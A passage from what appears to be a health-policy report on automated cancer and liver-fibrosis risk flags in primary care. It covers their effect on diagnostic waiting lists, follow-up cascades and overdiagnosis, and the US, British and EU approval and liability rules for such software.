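A permanent programme covering a whole region can add far more flags than a trial, which adds a few thousand over several months. Diagnostic overload begins when flags create more demand for confirmatory tests and follow-up than services can meet.

### A region that scores 300,000 patients

In the earlier 10,000-patient example, threshold A flagged 1,070 people and threshold B, the higher cut-off, flagged 248. If a region scores 300,000 similar patients in a year, A produces 32,100 flags and B produces 7,440. Suppose 60% of flagged patients accept a colonoscopy and the region's hospitals have 10,000 slots to spare after meeting their existing demand. Under A, 19,260 patients accept, so 9,260 are still waiting at the end of the year. Under B, 4,464 accept, and the hospitals have enough slots for all of them.

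At 10,000 slots a year, the last person in A's queue will wait about 48 weeks. That wait could cancel much of the flag's benefit, since even very high ColonFlag scores mostly identified people whose cancer would have been found within 18 months anyway. *Development of a multivariable prediction model* (Petrik, Keast and colleagues, 2020) cites research linking delays of up to a year after an abnormal stool test with more advanced cancer.

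A also finds fewer cancers in the first year. If the hospitals book A's patients in no particular order, 7.5% of those examined have cancer, so 10,000 colonoscopies find about 750 cancers. B finds 900 with fewer than 5,000 colonoscopies.

The load on diagnostic services depends heavily on how many people accept the test. In 26 community clinics in Oregon and California, Petrik and colleagues found that 34.8% of 1,596 patients with an abnormal stool test had a colonoscopy on record within six months. The review *The Value of Clinical Decision Support in Healthcare* gives a range of 25% to 55%. Follow-up is much higher in Australia's national bowel screening programme. *Disability status*, from the national health statistics agency AIHW, puts it at 87.3%, or 69.9% among people with a disability. AIHW warns that some data may be incomplete because returning the programme's forms is not mandatory.

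| Flagged patients who accept a colonoscopy | Colonoscopies needed, A | Still waiting after a year, A | Colonoscopies needed, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 11,235 | 1,235 | 2,604 |
| 60% | 19,260 | 9,260 | 4,464 |
| 87% | 27,927 | 17,927 | 6,473 |

The queue in the top row is short, but at 35% uptake, 1,560 of the 2,400 people with cancer whom A flags never have the test. All these uptake rates come from people who had a positive stool test, which is stronger evidence of a problem than a risk score. At Geisinger, where a nurse phoned people flagged by their blood count, 16% had a colonoscopy within six months.

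### The first year and the years after it

The first time a new flag runs, the software searches many years of records and finds everyone whose abnormal result nobody followed up, along with people whose scores have long been high. Later runs should find mainly people who have newly crossed the threshold.

If A produces 30% as many flags in its second year as in its first, or 9,630, then at 60% uptake these would need 5,778 colonoscopies. That would leave 4,222 of the 10,000 slots for the backlog, and the queue of 9,260 would take a little over two more years to clear. The share of flagged patients who have cancer would probably fall as well, because the first run would already have found many of the long-standing tumours. A service that judged the programme on its first year would therefore overestimate its later workload and yield.

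Repeat flags can keep the workload from falling. Of A's 32,100 flagged patients, 12,840 did not have a colonoscopy, and their blood results may be just as abnormal a year later. If the software also flags people again after a clear colonoscopy, and the numbers stay the same, the queue reaches 18,520 after two years and 27,780 after three. Scores that rise with age, such as FIB-4, also flag new people every year.

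Waits can become long before demand exceeds capacity. The number of referrals varies from week to week, and a slot that nobody fills in a quiet week is lost, while the extra patients from a busy week join the queue. The fuller the service, the fewer empty slots it has for catching up. A simple formula from queueing theory, for a single clinic with random arrivals, shows the effect:

average wait = t × u / (1 − u)

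Here t is the average time one test takes and u is the share of capacity in use. For a small clinic that can do 14 liver scans a week, t is half a day. The average wait is two days at 80% of capacity, four and a half days at 90%, nine and a half days at 95%, and about seven weeks at 99%. An extra 1.4 patients a week takes the clinic from 80% to 90%, which makes little difference to anyone, but another 1.4 would bring it to 100%, where the queue never stops growing.

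A large endoscopy unit copes better with random variation than a small one because variations among hundreds of patients tend to cancel out, but it is still sensitive to a few lost days. The median wait for all the main diagnostic tests in England rises every December because of the bank holidays, according to NHS England's *NHS Diagnostic Waiting Times and Activity Data* (2026). It was 3.4 weeks in December 2025 and 2.6 weeks a month later. Software that released thousands of flags in one night would cause a much bigger disruption.

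### Current waits

The assumption of 10,000 spare colonoscopies is optimistic for most of the UK. At the end of June 2026, 79,140 people in England were waiting for a colonoscopy, and 32.0% of them had waited six weeks or more. The official standard is under 1%, which the NHS last met across all the main tests in November 2013. The list had grown by 18.2% in a year, while monthly colonoscopies had fallen from 57,725 to 56,242. If practices scored three million people a year with threshold A, the resulting 192,600 colonoscopies would take up about three and a half months of England's output.

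| Service | Place and date | Official figure |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | England, June 2026 | 79,140 waiting, 32.0% for six weeks or more |
| All endoscopy, including bladder examinations | Scotland, September 2026 | 25,345 waits, 46.6% beyond six weeks |
| Endoscopy of the digestive tract | Ireland, December 2025 | 34,595 waiting for an appointment |
| Follow-up after a positive bowel screen | Australia | Median 60 days, or 82 for people with a disability |
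| Memory clinic, referral to diagnosis | England and Wales, 2025 | Median 137 days |
| Memory clinic, referral to first appointment | Australia, 2024 | 56% within three months |

The Scottish figures come from Public Health Scotland (2026) and the Irish ones from The Irish Times' *Health service failed to meet goal of cutting hospital waiting lists* (2026). Scotland's combined waiting list for eight tests had shrunk by 23.6% in a year, showing that long lists are not inevitable, but 683 of its endoscopy waits had lasted more than a year. Public Health Wales (2026) has set up a project with the local health boards to shorten waits for colonoscopy after bowel screening.

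Liver stiffness scans are not among the 15 tests that NHS England counts or the eight in the Scottish figures, so neither country's data give a national wait. *Freedom of Information Request*, an undated reply from James Paget University Hospital in the east of England, reported an 11-week wait, with 152 people on the list and one scanner, used one afternoon a week with some extra weekend clinics. Those figures imply about 14 scans a week. If the clinic is already full, five extra referrals a week would add 260 people to the list and nearly 19 weeks to the wait within a year.

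Memory clinics are under similar pressure. HQIP, which commissions national clinical audits, reports that the median wait from referral to diagnosis in England and Wales rose by five days after the 2023 audit, to 137 days. The National Audit of Dementia's *Spotlight Audit in Memory Assessment Services 2023* (2024) gave a mean wait of 151 days in 2023, pulled above the median by a few very long waits, with a range between services of 44 to 347 days. NHS England's *Evaluation of an 18 week Referral to treatment pathway* (2026) reports that London's clinics now work to the national 18-week pathway. That is 126 days, which is shorter than the national median wait. AIHW's *Action 4* gives a figure for Australia, but it covers only clinics in a research registry.

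HQIP also reports about two referrals for every 1,000 people in the areas the clinics serve. If that is a yearly rate, software that flagged one in every 100 people aged 65 or over could nearly double referrals, provided GPs referred everyone it flagged.

### What follows a flag besides the test

Flags create work beyond the colonoscopy. At Geisinger's rate of about 1.4 nurse hours per flag, A's 32,100 flags would occupy 23 full-time nurses and B's 7,440 would occupy about five. Flags also lead to GP appointments, repeat blood counts, ferritin tests and perhaps a second conversation when the results disagree.

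A care cascade is a chain of further care that starts with one unexpected result. *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing* followed 14,017 older Americans who had a routine heart tracing, urine test or thyroid test at a yearly check-up. Within 90 days, 23.7% had at least one event that could have been part of a cascade, including further laboratory tests for 13.5%, visits for 8.6%, imaging for 6.6% and a procedure for 3.9%. But many people of that age would have had such care anyway. The researchers attributed only 6.1 events per 100 patients to the heart tracing and 5.4 to the urine test, and found no increase after the thyroid test.

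The attributable cost was also small, at $9.62 per patient for the heart tracing. That average includes everyone whose tracing was normal, whereas every flagged patient has a result that somebody has to explain. A cascade also costs more once it includes a scan. If software flags a raised platelet count, for instance, the GP may order a CT scan of the whole trunk, which can show harmless lumps in several organs.

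*Incidental findings on non-contrast abdominal computed tomography in an asymptomatic population* covers people without symptoms whose scans showed something unexpected. Radiology reports recommended follow-up for 36 of them, and the study has data on 15 who had it. Three had surgery. Follow-up cost 44,988 Swiss francs in total, including 35,208 for one person with a liver lesion, and the median cost was 771. Most follow-ups are cheap, but a region with thousands of them will have some very expensive ones.

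*A Just Standard* summarises a comparison by researchers at UK Biobank, a large health study of volunteers, which shows how much the amount of follow-up depends on how thoroughly scans are reviewed. When radiologists reviewed the scans of 1,000 healthy participants, they found something potentially serious in 179, of whom 21 proved to have serious disease. When the radiographers who took the scans flagged only those that concerned them, and a radiologist checked the flagged scans, 18 people needed follow-up and five had serious disease. The second method missed 16 of the 21 but gave 145 fewer people a false alarm. Many participants reported harm to their emotional well-being, finances, insurance or work, and most of these turned out to have nothing serious.

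*Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey* reports that most of 991 US internists had seen cascades of follow-up care that found nothing worth treating yet harmed patients and the doctors. Doctors probably remember the worst cases best, so the survey doesn't show how often such cascades happen.

The main risks of colonoscopy are bleeding and a tear in the bowel wall. If two in 1,000 colonoscopies caused a serious complication, A would eventually lead to serious complications in about 36 people without cancer, and B in about seven. People with certain polyps also need repeat colonoscopies for years afterwards. If one in ten of A's 19,260 patients needed another after three years, that would add 1,926 colonoscopies that first-year calculations leave out.

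Referral also burdens patients. Petrik and colleagues list the price of the procedure and the laxative preparation, a day off work, the difficulty of finding someone to drive the patient home, and fear of the result. These burdens may be worth bearing for the 62-year-old woman with anaemia, whose risk is 5 in 100, but they are harder to justify for a person at the bottom of A's range.

### Patients with symptoms in the same queue

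Flagged patients and patients with symptoms need the same endoscopists. Suppose a hospital has 100 colonoscopy slots this month and 100 patients with symptoms, 8% of whom have cancer. Then 100 more patients join the list from the group flagged by A but not by B, in which 3.65% have cancer. If the hospital takes people in no particular order, it examines about 50 from each group and finds about six cancers this month instead of eight, while the other 100 patients wait.

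Hospitals usually have a faster queue for suspected cancer, which can make the problem worse. A GP who uses it for a flagged patient moves them ahead of people on the routine list, who may include someone with months of diarrhoea whose symptoms did not meet the cancer criteria. If a colonoscopy finds no cancer, a flagged patient who feels well gets only reassurance about a worry that the flag created. The person with diarrhoea has more to gain, because the test may find an inflamed bowel, which doctors can treat, or at least help to explain why they feel ill.

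A person flagged at threshold B has a 20% chance of cancer and should go ahead of most people with symptoms, so displacement isn't always harmful. The harm comes when the flagged people with the lowest risk displace people with symptoms.

How often this happens in practice is unknown. None of the flag trials described earlier measured whether other patients waited longer, and no known study has measured displacement by a primary-care flag. The closest evidence is the capacity model by Chan and colleagues, but a hospital can't use its simulations to work out how many of its own patients would lose their place. A trial could measure displacement by recording waits for everyone referred to the same endoscopy units, flagged or not.

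### Overdiagnosis and lead time

Some of the extra diagnoses in the first year of a programme would have been made later anyway, and the time gained is called the lead time. Others are overdiagnoses of disease that would have stayed harmless. Both raise the number of diagnoses at first, and nobody can tell them apart in an individual patient, because doctors treat the disease and never see what would have happened without treatment.

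Waiting makes it possible to tell earlier diagnosis from overdiagnosis in a population. Suppose a region normally diagnoses 1,000 bowel cancers a year, and a flag brings 400 of each following year's diagnoses forward. The region diagnoses 1,400 in the first year. In the second, 400 cases have already been diagnosed but another 400 arrive early from the third, so the total is back to 1,000. If the region then switches the flag off, it diagnoses only 600 the next year, and the total over the three years is the same as it would have been without the flag. If, several years later, the cumulative total is still 100 higher than in a similar region, about 100 of the diagnoses were overdiagnosis. Without a comparison region, a general rise in bowel cancer could be mistaken for overdiagnosis.

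*Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* (The ASCO Post, 2026) reports on the NHS-Galleri trial of a yearly blood test for many cancers. The tested group had 14% fewer stage IV cancers, but the trial missed its primary endpoint, a significant fall in stage III and IV cancers combined. It is too early to tell how many of the group's 237 extra cancers were overdiagnosed.

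Lead time and overdiagnosis also affect capacity differently. Lead time brings treatment forward, which causes a temporary surge in surgery, while overdiagnosis adds operations, scans and clinic visits that nobody would otherwise have needed. In liver disease, the extra work is mostly monitoring. After the Kaiser Permanente hospital in Los Angeles introduced its FIB-4 tool, the number of patients whose scan showed the mildest stage of scarring rose from 9 to 120, according to Stein and colleagues. The hospital has to monitor all of these patients, though only some of their livers would have got worse.

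### When flags reduce demand

Supporters of flags reply that a risk score can also reduce referrals. If GPs currently refer everyone with a vaguely suspicious result, a better score would let them refer fewer patients. If there is already a waiting list, hospitals can at least use the score to see the patients most likely to have cancer first.

*Prediction of advanced colonic neoplasm in symptomatic patients* provides good evidence for ranking patients by risk. It covers people who already qualified for a fast-track colonoscopy, and its score combines age with the results of three stool samples, among other factors. Putting the highest-scoring half first would have placed 98% of the bowel cancers and 77% of the advanced polyps in the first half of the queue, without changing the total number of colonoscopies.

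ColonFlag is less suitable for this purpose. Putri and colleagues report that it performs better when the tumour is on the right side of the bowel and when the cancer is advanced. That suits a queue in which the most urgent patients should be seen first. But in the UK data of Holt and colleagues, about nine-tenths of the cancers were in people without very high scores, so using ColonFlag to remove people from the queue would be dangerous. A ranking by age and sex alone might do almost as well. The studies described earlier tested ColonFlag on people in general practice or at screening, not on people already referred, who have more symptoms and more abnormal blood counts. A hospital would need to check that the score still distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk patients in this group.

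Automatic fibrosis scoring has produced both effects. In Newcastle, liver referrals rose from 2,566 in 2019/20 to 4,964 in 2023/24, and the average wait for a routine clinic appointment was about nine months. Brown's *Direct to Fibroscan Pathway* describes how the hospital began sending patients with suspected fatty liver straight to a scan. Of the 215 people invited in the second half of 2024, 163 came, and 118 of these left the queue and went back to their GP without seeing a specialist. The share of liver patients treated within the 18-week target rose from 68.9% to 88% in six months. The scans cannot account for the whole improvement, because 118 appointments are only about 5% of the referrals the clinic would expect in that time. Brown thinks GPs could reduce demand further by calculating FIB-4 before they refer.

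In Los Angeles, most of the patients were not in any queue. After the tool arrived, the average number of laboratory tests per patient in the year after a scan fell from 7.2 to 5.3, and the share having a liver biopsy fell from 8.7% to 2.7%. But the hospital scanned 843 people instead of 115. Multiplying the averages gives about 4,470 laboratory tests instead of 830, 23 biopsies instead of 10, and 108 referrals to liver specialists instead of three. Stein and colleagues counted only people who had a scan, so some of the extra patients may have had blood tests and referrals in earlier years that don't appear in the figures. Even so, a drop of about two laboratory tests per patient is too small to offset a sevenfold increase in patients.

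A risk score need not add to demand where it replaces referrals that GPs already make. In US primary care, where doctors seldom follow up a high FIB-4 score, there are few referrals to replace, so a flag that works will add to demand. Before switching on a flag, a service can check which case applies by counting how many of the patients it would flag are already on a waiting list.

### Controlling the flow

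Several controls can keep a flag's referrals within capacity. The figures below show the effect of some of them on the region's 300,000 patients in the first year. The stool-test row assumes 60% of people return the kit and 87% of those with a positive result accept a colonoscopy, the rate in Australia. Like the earlier example, it also assumes the stool test is as accurate in flagged people as in others.

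| Approach | Colonoscopies done | Cancers found | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold A, booked in no particular order | 10,000 | About 750 | 9,260 |
| Threshold A, highest scores first | 10,000 | About 1,100 | 9,260 |
| Threshold A for a third of the patients | 6,420 | 480 | 0 |
| Threshold B for everyone | 4,464 | 900 | 0 |
| Threshold A, with a stool test first | 2,690 | About 1,130 | 0 |

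**Staged rollout.** A region can start in a few practices, or start everywhere with a high threshold. The figures in the table support the high threshold, because the first patients examined are then the most likely to have cancer. Starting in a few practices is better for learning, because a mistake in the rules affects fewer people. The region could do both by running B in a tenth of its practices for three months, measuring uptake, and then extending B to the rest before considering a lower threshold.

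**Weekly caps and ranked lists.** With 10,000 spare slots a year, the hospitals can examine about 192 extra people a week, which allows about 320 flags at 60% uptake. Software with a weekly cap releases that many and holds the rest, so a first run through old records does not send out 32,100 flags overnight. The held flags need to be ranked so that the highest scores go first and a new blood result can move someone up. A cap also means that some people will have been identified as above the threshold but not told. At 320 a week, A's first batch would take almost two years to release. If the region can't accept that delay, it should raise the threshold.

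**Stool tests before colonoscopy.** The stool test finds slightly more cancers than ranking A does, with about a quarter of the colonoscopies. But laboratories must process 19,260 kits, and someone must chase the people who don't return them. The result also depends on people accepting the follow-up colonoscopy. If only 34.8% did, as in the US community clinics, the region would find about 450 cancers. Petrik and colleagues built a model to predict who was unlikely to go, so that staff could focus on those patients. The model distinguished them from other patients only modestly (C statistic 0.63). Uptake ranged from 20% to 48% across the clinics, which suggests that how a clinic organises follow-up matters at least as much as who its patients are.

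Running threshold A for everyone without a stool test would take 9,260 extra colonoscopies in the first year. Funding alone may not provide them quickly, because training endoscopists takes time. Liver scans are easier to expand because technicians can do them, but they still need funding. James Paget University Hospital said that its current staffing was a tenth of a full-time post and that it would need at least one full-time post to offer GPs direct access. Parallel Parliament's *Liver Diseases* (2025) reports that only 14 of England's community diagnostic centres, which offer tests outside the main hospitals, provided the scans in February 2025. In March 2026, an Australian government advisory committee rejected public funding for the scans in fatty liver disease because it was not convinced that funding would change treatment or improve outcomes (Calafiore, 2026, *‘Disappointing’: MSAC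 rejects funding bid for FibroScan*). Patients flagged in Australia may therefore have to pay for their own scans.

The region should agree before launch when to stop releasing flags. It might pause them when the queue of flagged patients exceeds four weeks of spare slots, about 770 people, or when waits for patients with symptoms have risen for two months in a row. If the rule were tied to England's 1% standard, the region could never start. The head of the endoscopy service, who sees the queue first, should be able to order the pause without asking the practices or the software company. Patients who already have a flag should keep their place and get an honest estimate of the wait. When the pause ends, the software should release the held-back flags at the weekly cap, since sending them all at once would recreate the first-year surge.

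## Approval, legal duties and responsibility for referral decisions

A region that wants to release risk flags must first find out whether the software needs regulatory approval. The US, Great Britain and the European Union all define a medical device by its intended purpose, so a program can be a device without any hardware. Software that estimates patients' risk of bowel cancer has a medical purpose and is therefore a device unless an exemption applies, whereas software that lists patients who missed an appointment is administrative.

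### The US exemption for decision support

Congress created an exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies it. Software is exempt if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine.
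- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not replace or direct their judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

| Condition | FIB-4 alert that shows the formula | Blood-count model such as ColonFlag | Heart-tracing model such as DULCE's |
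|---|---|---|---|
| No image, signal or pattern | Met | Probably met | Not met |
| Medical information | Met | Probably met | Not met |
| Supports a professional's decision | Met, or the FDA does not enforce | Probably the same | Not met |
| Basis open to review | Met if the alert shows its inputs and cut-offs | Depends on what the developer discloses | Makes no difference to the outcome |
| Likely status | Outside FDA oversight in practice | Uncertain | Device |

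A FIB-4 flag uses finished laboratory results from the record, such as an AST of 45. These results are medical information, although the instrument software that produces them is a device. An alert that offered a choice between a scan, a referral and a repeat test would plainly support the GP's decision. Whether an alert that proposed only a scan would do so is less clear, because the FDA treats a single specific output as a directive. Since January 2026, however, the agency has not intended to enforce device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy gives weaker protection than an exemption, because the software is still legally a device and the FDA can change its policy without Congress.

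ColonFlag, the blood-count model, can use earlier blood counts, and the FDA regards repeated measurements of a signal as a pattern. The FDA's examples do not set a clear limit. Software that analyses several readings of troponin, a protein that heart damage releases, over 24 hours is a device, but software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry can be exempt. Blood counts taken a year apart are much less frequent than either, so they probably count as separate results. Producing a risk score does not necessarily bring software under FDA oversight either. One of the FDA's examples of software it will not oversee predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same software would remain under oversight if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

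The harder condition for ColonFlag is that a GP must be able to review the basis of the recommendation. The FDA gives the example of software, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It classes this software as a device because clinicians do not learn which parts of the record it used, how independent the training and test data were, or which variables influenced the result. An alert that showed only a ColonFlag score of 99.8 would fail the condition for the same reasons. The developer could list the inputs, describe the patients in the validation studies and point out that a fall in haemoglobin contributed most to this woman's score. It is debatable whether a GP could then independently judge the output of many decision trees, and the FDA notes that some developers may need to test this with users.

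Software that analyses an ECG waveform is a device, however clearly it explains its output. Even a program that takes five heartbeat intervals from a recording and recommends further tests falls outside the exemption. However, software can use a clinician's written finding in an ECG report, such as "signs of atrial fibrillation", as medical information.

Whether a flag counts as a device also depends on who receives it. The FDA counts nurses as health professionals, so an exempt flag could go to a team like Geisinger's. The same flag sent straight to a patient would be a device, as would software that made referrals without leaving the decision to a professional.

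The four conditions come from the statute and did not change in 2026, as FDA staff explained in a webinar, but the agency now interprets them differently. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave a risk score for a specific disease did not qualify for the exemption, so a FIB-4 alert would not have qualified. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics argued that parts of the 2022 guidance had no basis in the statute. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA issued the revised guidance on 6 January without asking for public comment, which is unusual for a change of this size. The agency reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The guidance is not binding, so a developer who relies on it should be ready for another change.

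### Disclosure and discrimination rules in the US

Software that the FDA does not regulate may still have to come with a description of how it works. The US government certifies electronic record systems, and its 2023 rule HTI-1 covers predictive tools that vendors supply as part of them. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) quotes the rule's definition, which includes any technology that derives relationships from training data and then produces a prediction or recommendation. The definition does not depend on risk, so it would cover ColonFlag and probably FIB-4, whose developers fitted the formula to patient data.

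The vendor must provide what officials call a model card for each tool. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists its contents as the developer, funding source, intended use, unsuitable uses, training and test data, and any use of demographic data. Users must be able to read the card in plain language. A hospital that builds a model itself or buys one separately from its record system may never receive a card.

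The federal health IT office has proposed to abolish the requirement that vendors supply model cards. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* presents the proposal, HTI-5, as a way to reduce costs for vendors and providers. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* adds that the office cites a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. The change would take effect only with a final rule, so vendors must still supply the cards. In a February letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label. A GP with a patient in the room is unlikely to read one, so the federal office may be right about everyday use. But the people who choose software for a health system need this information, and without the requirement they would have to negotiate for it.

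Health systems would also need to know a tool's inputs to comply with anti-discrimination law. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule gave these programmes until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. FIB-4 uses age, and ColonFlag uses age and sex. The rule does not ban such inputs, and a health system could defend the higher FIB-4 cut-off for people over 65 with evidence that the standard cut-off wrongly flags too many of them. The duty falls on the health system, not the developer, so the proposed HTI-5 rule would leave hospitals responsible for inputs that vendors no longer had to disclose. It is unclear how actively the government now enforces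 this duty.

### Great Britain

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Under its guidance, decision support software is usually a device if it applies automated reasoning, even a simple calculation. A FIB-4 alert that is not subject to FDA oversight in the US is therefore likely to be a device in Great Britain.

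Under the current rules, the manufacturer of a class I device, the lowest risk class, declares that the product complies and registers it, so no one outside the company may have checked it. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility, post-market surveillance*, many AI products are self-declared class I devices, so little is known about their risks and benefits. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor their products after sale, according to the consultancy RegDesk. Devices with the EU's CE mark can also be sold in Great Britain until 2028 or 2030, depending on the type, according to Reed Smith.

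In May 2026, the MHRA (2026) published draft regulations on what manufacturers must do before selling a device. MHRA's *Implementation of the future regulations* explains that they would change the classification of several types of device. According to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), the regulations are expected to be adopted in December 2026 and take effect in June 2027 if Parliament agrees, so the old classes still apply. The draft would also let a manufacturer get approval for planned software changes in advance. For example, the developer of a blood-count model could agree how it will retrain the model each year and how accurate each new version must be.

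The MHRA also set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which published its recommendations on 10 September 2026 after hearing from more than 12,000 people. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) lists the main ones:

- New AI models should start under close supervision and earn fuller authorisation through performance in real use.
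- Manufacturers should monitor devices throughout their working life.
- The public should be able to search for safety information, including adverse incidents, about each device.
- The MHRA should have stronger enforcement powers.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) also thinks some class I products may need more than self-registration, which could affect many referral flags. None of this is law, and the Commission says a cross-government response will follow.

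Two NHS safety standards apply in England whatever the device class. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer of a health IT system to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 requires the organisation that uses the system to assess and manage the risks in its own setting. For a FIB-4 flag, the manufacturer should have identified the danger of reading liver enzymes in the wrong units. The practice should check which units its laboratory uses and test the flag locally before relying on it.

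NHS sources differ on how binding the clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 are. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that compliance is legally required. Its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. This means they must take the standards seriously but can depart from them for a good reason. Since February 2026, ministers have had powers to bind IT suppliers as well as health bodies, and NHS England expects future versions to use these powers. Focus groups in the review considered current enforcement too weak and found gaps in how the standards cover AI. A consultation on the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

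### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. This would cover the heart-tracing model. Software that works mainly on blood results comes under a parallel regulation for laboratory tests. A blood-count model for cancer would probably be in class C, the second-highest of four, and FIB-4 software would probably be in a lower class but still need an outside assessment. Older products can stay on sale during transition periods that end between 2027 and 2029.

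The AI Act adds duties for AI that is a medical device or a safety component of one, if the device needs an outside assessment. Developers of these "high-risk" systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep automatic logs and design for human oversight. Hospitals that use the systems must follow the instructions, monitor them and assign trained people to oversee them. The ColonFlag and DULCE models would probably count as high-risk. FIB-4 probably would not, because the Act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its output, and people wrote the FIB-4 formula in advance.

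These duties do not apply to any flag yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force in July 2026 and postponed them. According to a European Parliament summary, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Industry groups had asked for medical devices to follow only the device regulations. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that the final compromise rejected this, so developers will have to comply with both sets of rules.

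### Responsibility in four cases

Approval does not settle who is liable when a flagged patient comes to harm. No court is known to have ruled on a referral flag, so the best guide to English law is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding legal statement published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges, lawyers and academics. It covers unintended harm and concludes that existing law can cope without a special regime for AI. US malpractice law varies by state but, like English law, generally depends on what a reasonably careful clinician would have done.

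| What happens | Clinician | Health system | Flag developer | Record vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses a correct flag | Liable if no responsible body of clinicians would have done so | Answers for its employees | Little exposure | Little exposure |
| Follows a wrong flag | Protected if reliance was reasonable | Liable if it chose the tool or trained staff carelessly | Exposed if the model was faulty | Exposed if it supplied wrong data |
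| Never sees the flag | Probably not liable | The likeliest target | Exposed if its software failed to send the flag | Exposed if its system lost the alert |
| Has no part in an automatic referral | Little exposure until a result arrives | The likeliest target | More exposed than with sign-off | Exposed if the booking link failed |

**A clinician dismisses a correct flag.** Suppose the software flags the 62-year-old woman with a haemoglobin of 10.8, her GP closes the alert, and a year later she is diagnosed with bowel cancer. Under the Bolam test, the GP was not negligent if a responsible body of GPs would have done the same and their view withstands logical analysis. A GP who saw an alert for a 2% risk, asked about symptoms and found none would have a good defence, since NICE's referral threshold is 3%. Doing nothing about a 20% risk would be much harder to defend.

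A clinician might be negligent for not using a tool. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) describes the Taskforce's example of a radiologist who does not use an AI system that is effective at finding tumours. The GP's notes will be important evidence. If the GP recorded no reason for dismissing an alert, the main evidence may be a log showing that they closed it after two seconds. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, advises clinicians to record why they followed or overrode a recommendation.

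The woman must also prove that the delay probably caused her harm. If a prompt colonoscopy would have given her a 70% chance of cure and she now has 40%, she can argue that she would probably have been cured. If the delay cut her chance from 45% to 25%, she would probably lose, because the cancer was more likely than not to kill her anyway. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords rejected a claim by a man whose chance of surviving ten years had fallen from 42% to 25%.

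**A clinician follows a wrong flag.** A false positive does not show that the software is faulty, since most flags at a low threshold are false even when it works as designed. Suppose instead that an update to the record system swaps the codes for AST and ALT. A 62-year-old man has an AST of 36, an ALT of 90 and a platelet count of 200. His FIB-4 is 1.18, below every cut-off, but the software calculates 4.65 and recommends a referral. The clinician refers him, and a liver biopsy later causes bleeding.

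If the alert showed "AST 90" beside a laboratory report of 36, the patient's lawyers could argue that the GP should have noticed. A GP could not spot the same mistake inside a machine-learning score, so relying on the score would be easier to defend. However, the Taskforce regards failure to understand a tool well enough as evidence of negligence, so not knowing how the score works would not be a sufficient defence.

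If the GP acted reasonably, the man has to claim against someone else. An NHS trust (a hospital organisation) has a duty of care that it cannot delegate, so it is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the software. The trust could then try to recover money from the vendor or developer under their contract or, as Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes, by claiming a contribution. A direct claim by the man against the developer for a defective product is uncertain because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not clearly cover software that is not part of a physical product. The Law Commission is reviewing this. The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

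Some flags may run on a general-purpose language model, as TrajOnco does. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the Taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they could not foresee. A claim would be stronger against the company that turned the model into a cancer flag than against the company that trained it.

If nobody saw the woman's flag because nobody opened her record, her GP did not ignore it. The likely claim is that the practice or health system installed a flag without a reliable way to deliver it. If a vendor's update broke the connection, the health system could seek to recover its costs from the vendor. In the US trial of an autoimmune disease flag, the alert stopped working because a laboratory test was renamed, and someone in the health system should have been watching for that fault.

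It is untested whether a health system becomes responsible for a patient as soon as its software flags her. The weekly cap described earlier would hold back some flags for almost two years. A patient diagnosed with cancer in that time could obtain a log showing when the region's software put her above the threshold. The region could reply that she would have had no flag without the programme, and that it released the highest scores first because it had too few colonoscopies. This defence is reasonable but would be stronger if the region had published its policy. It is also unclear whether a regional body that runs the software but does not treat patients owes them a duty of care.

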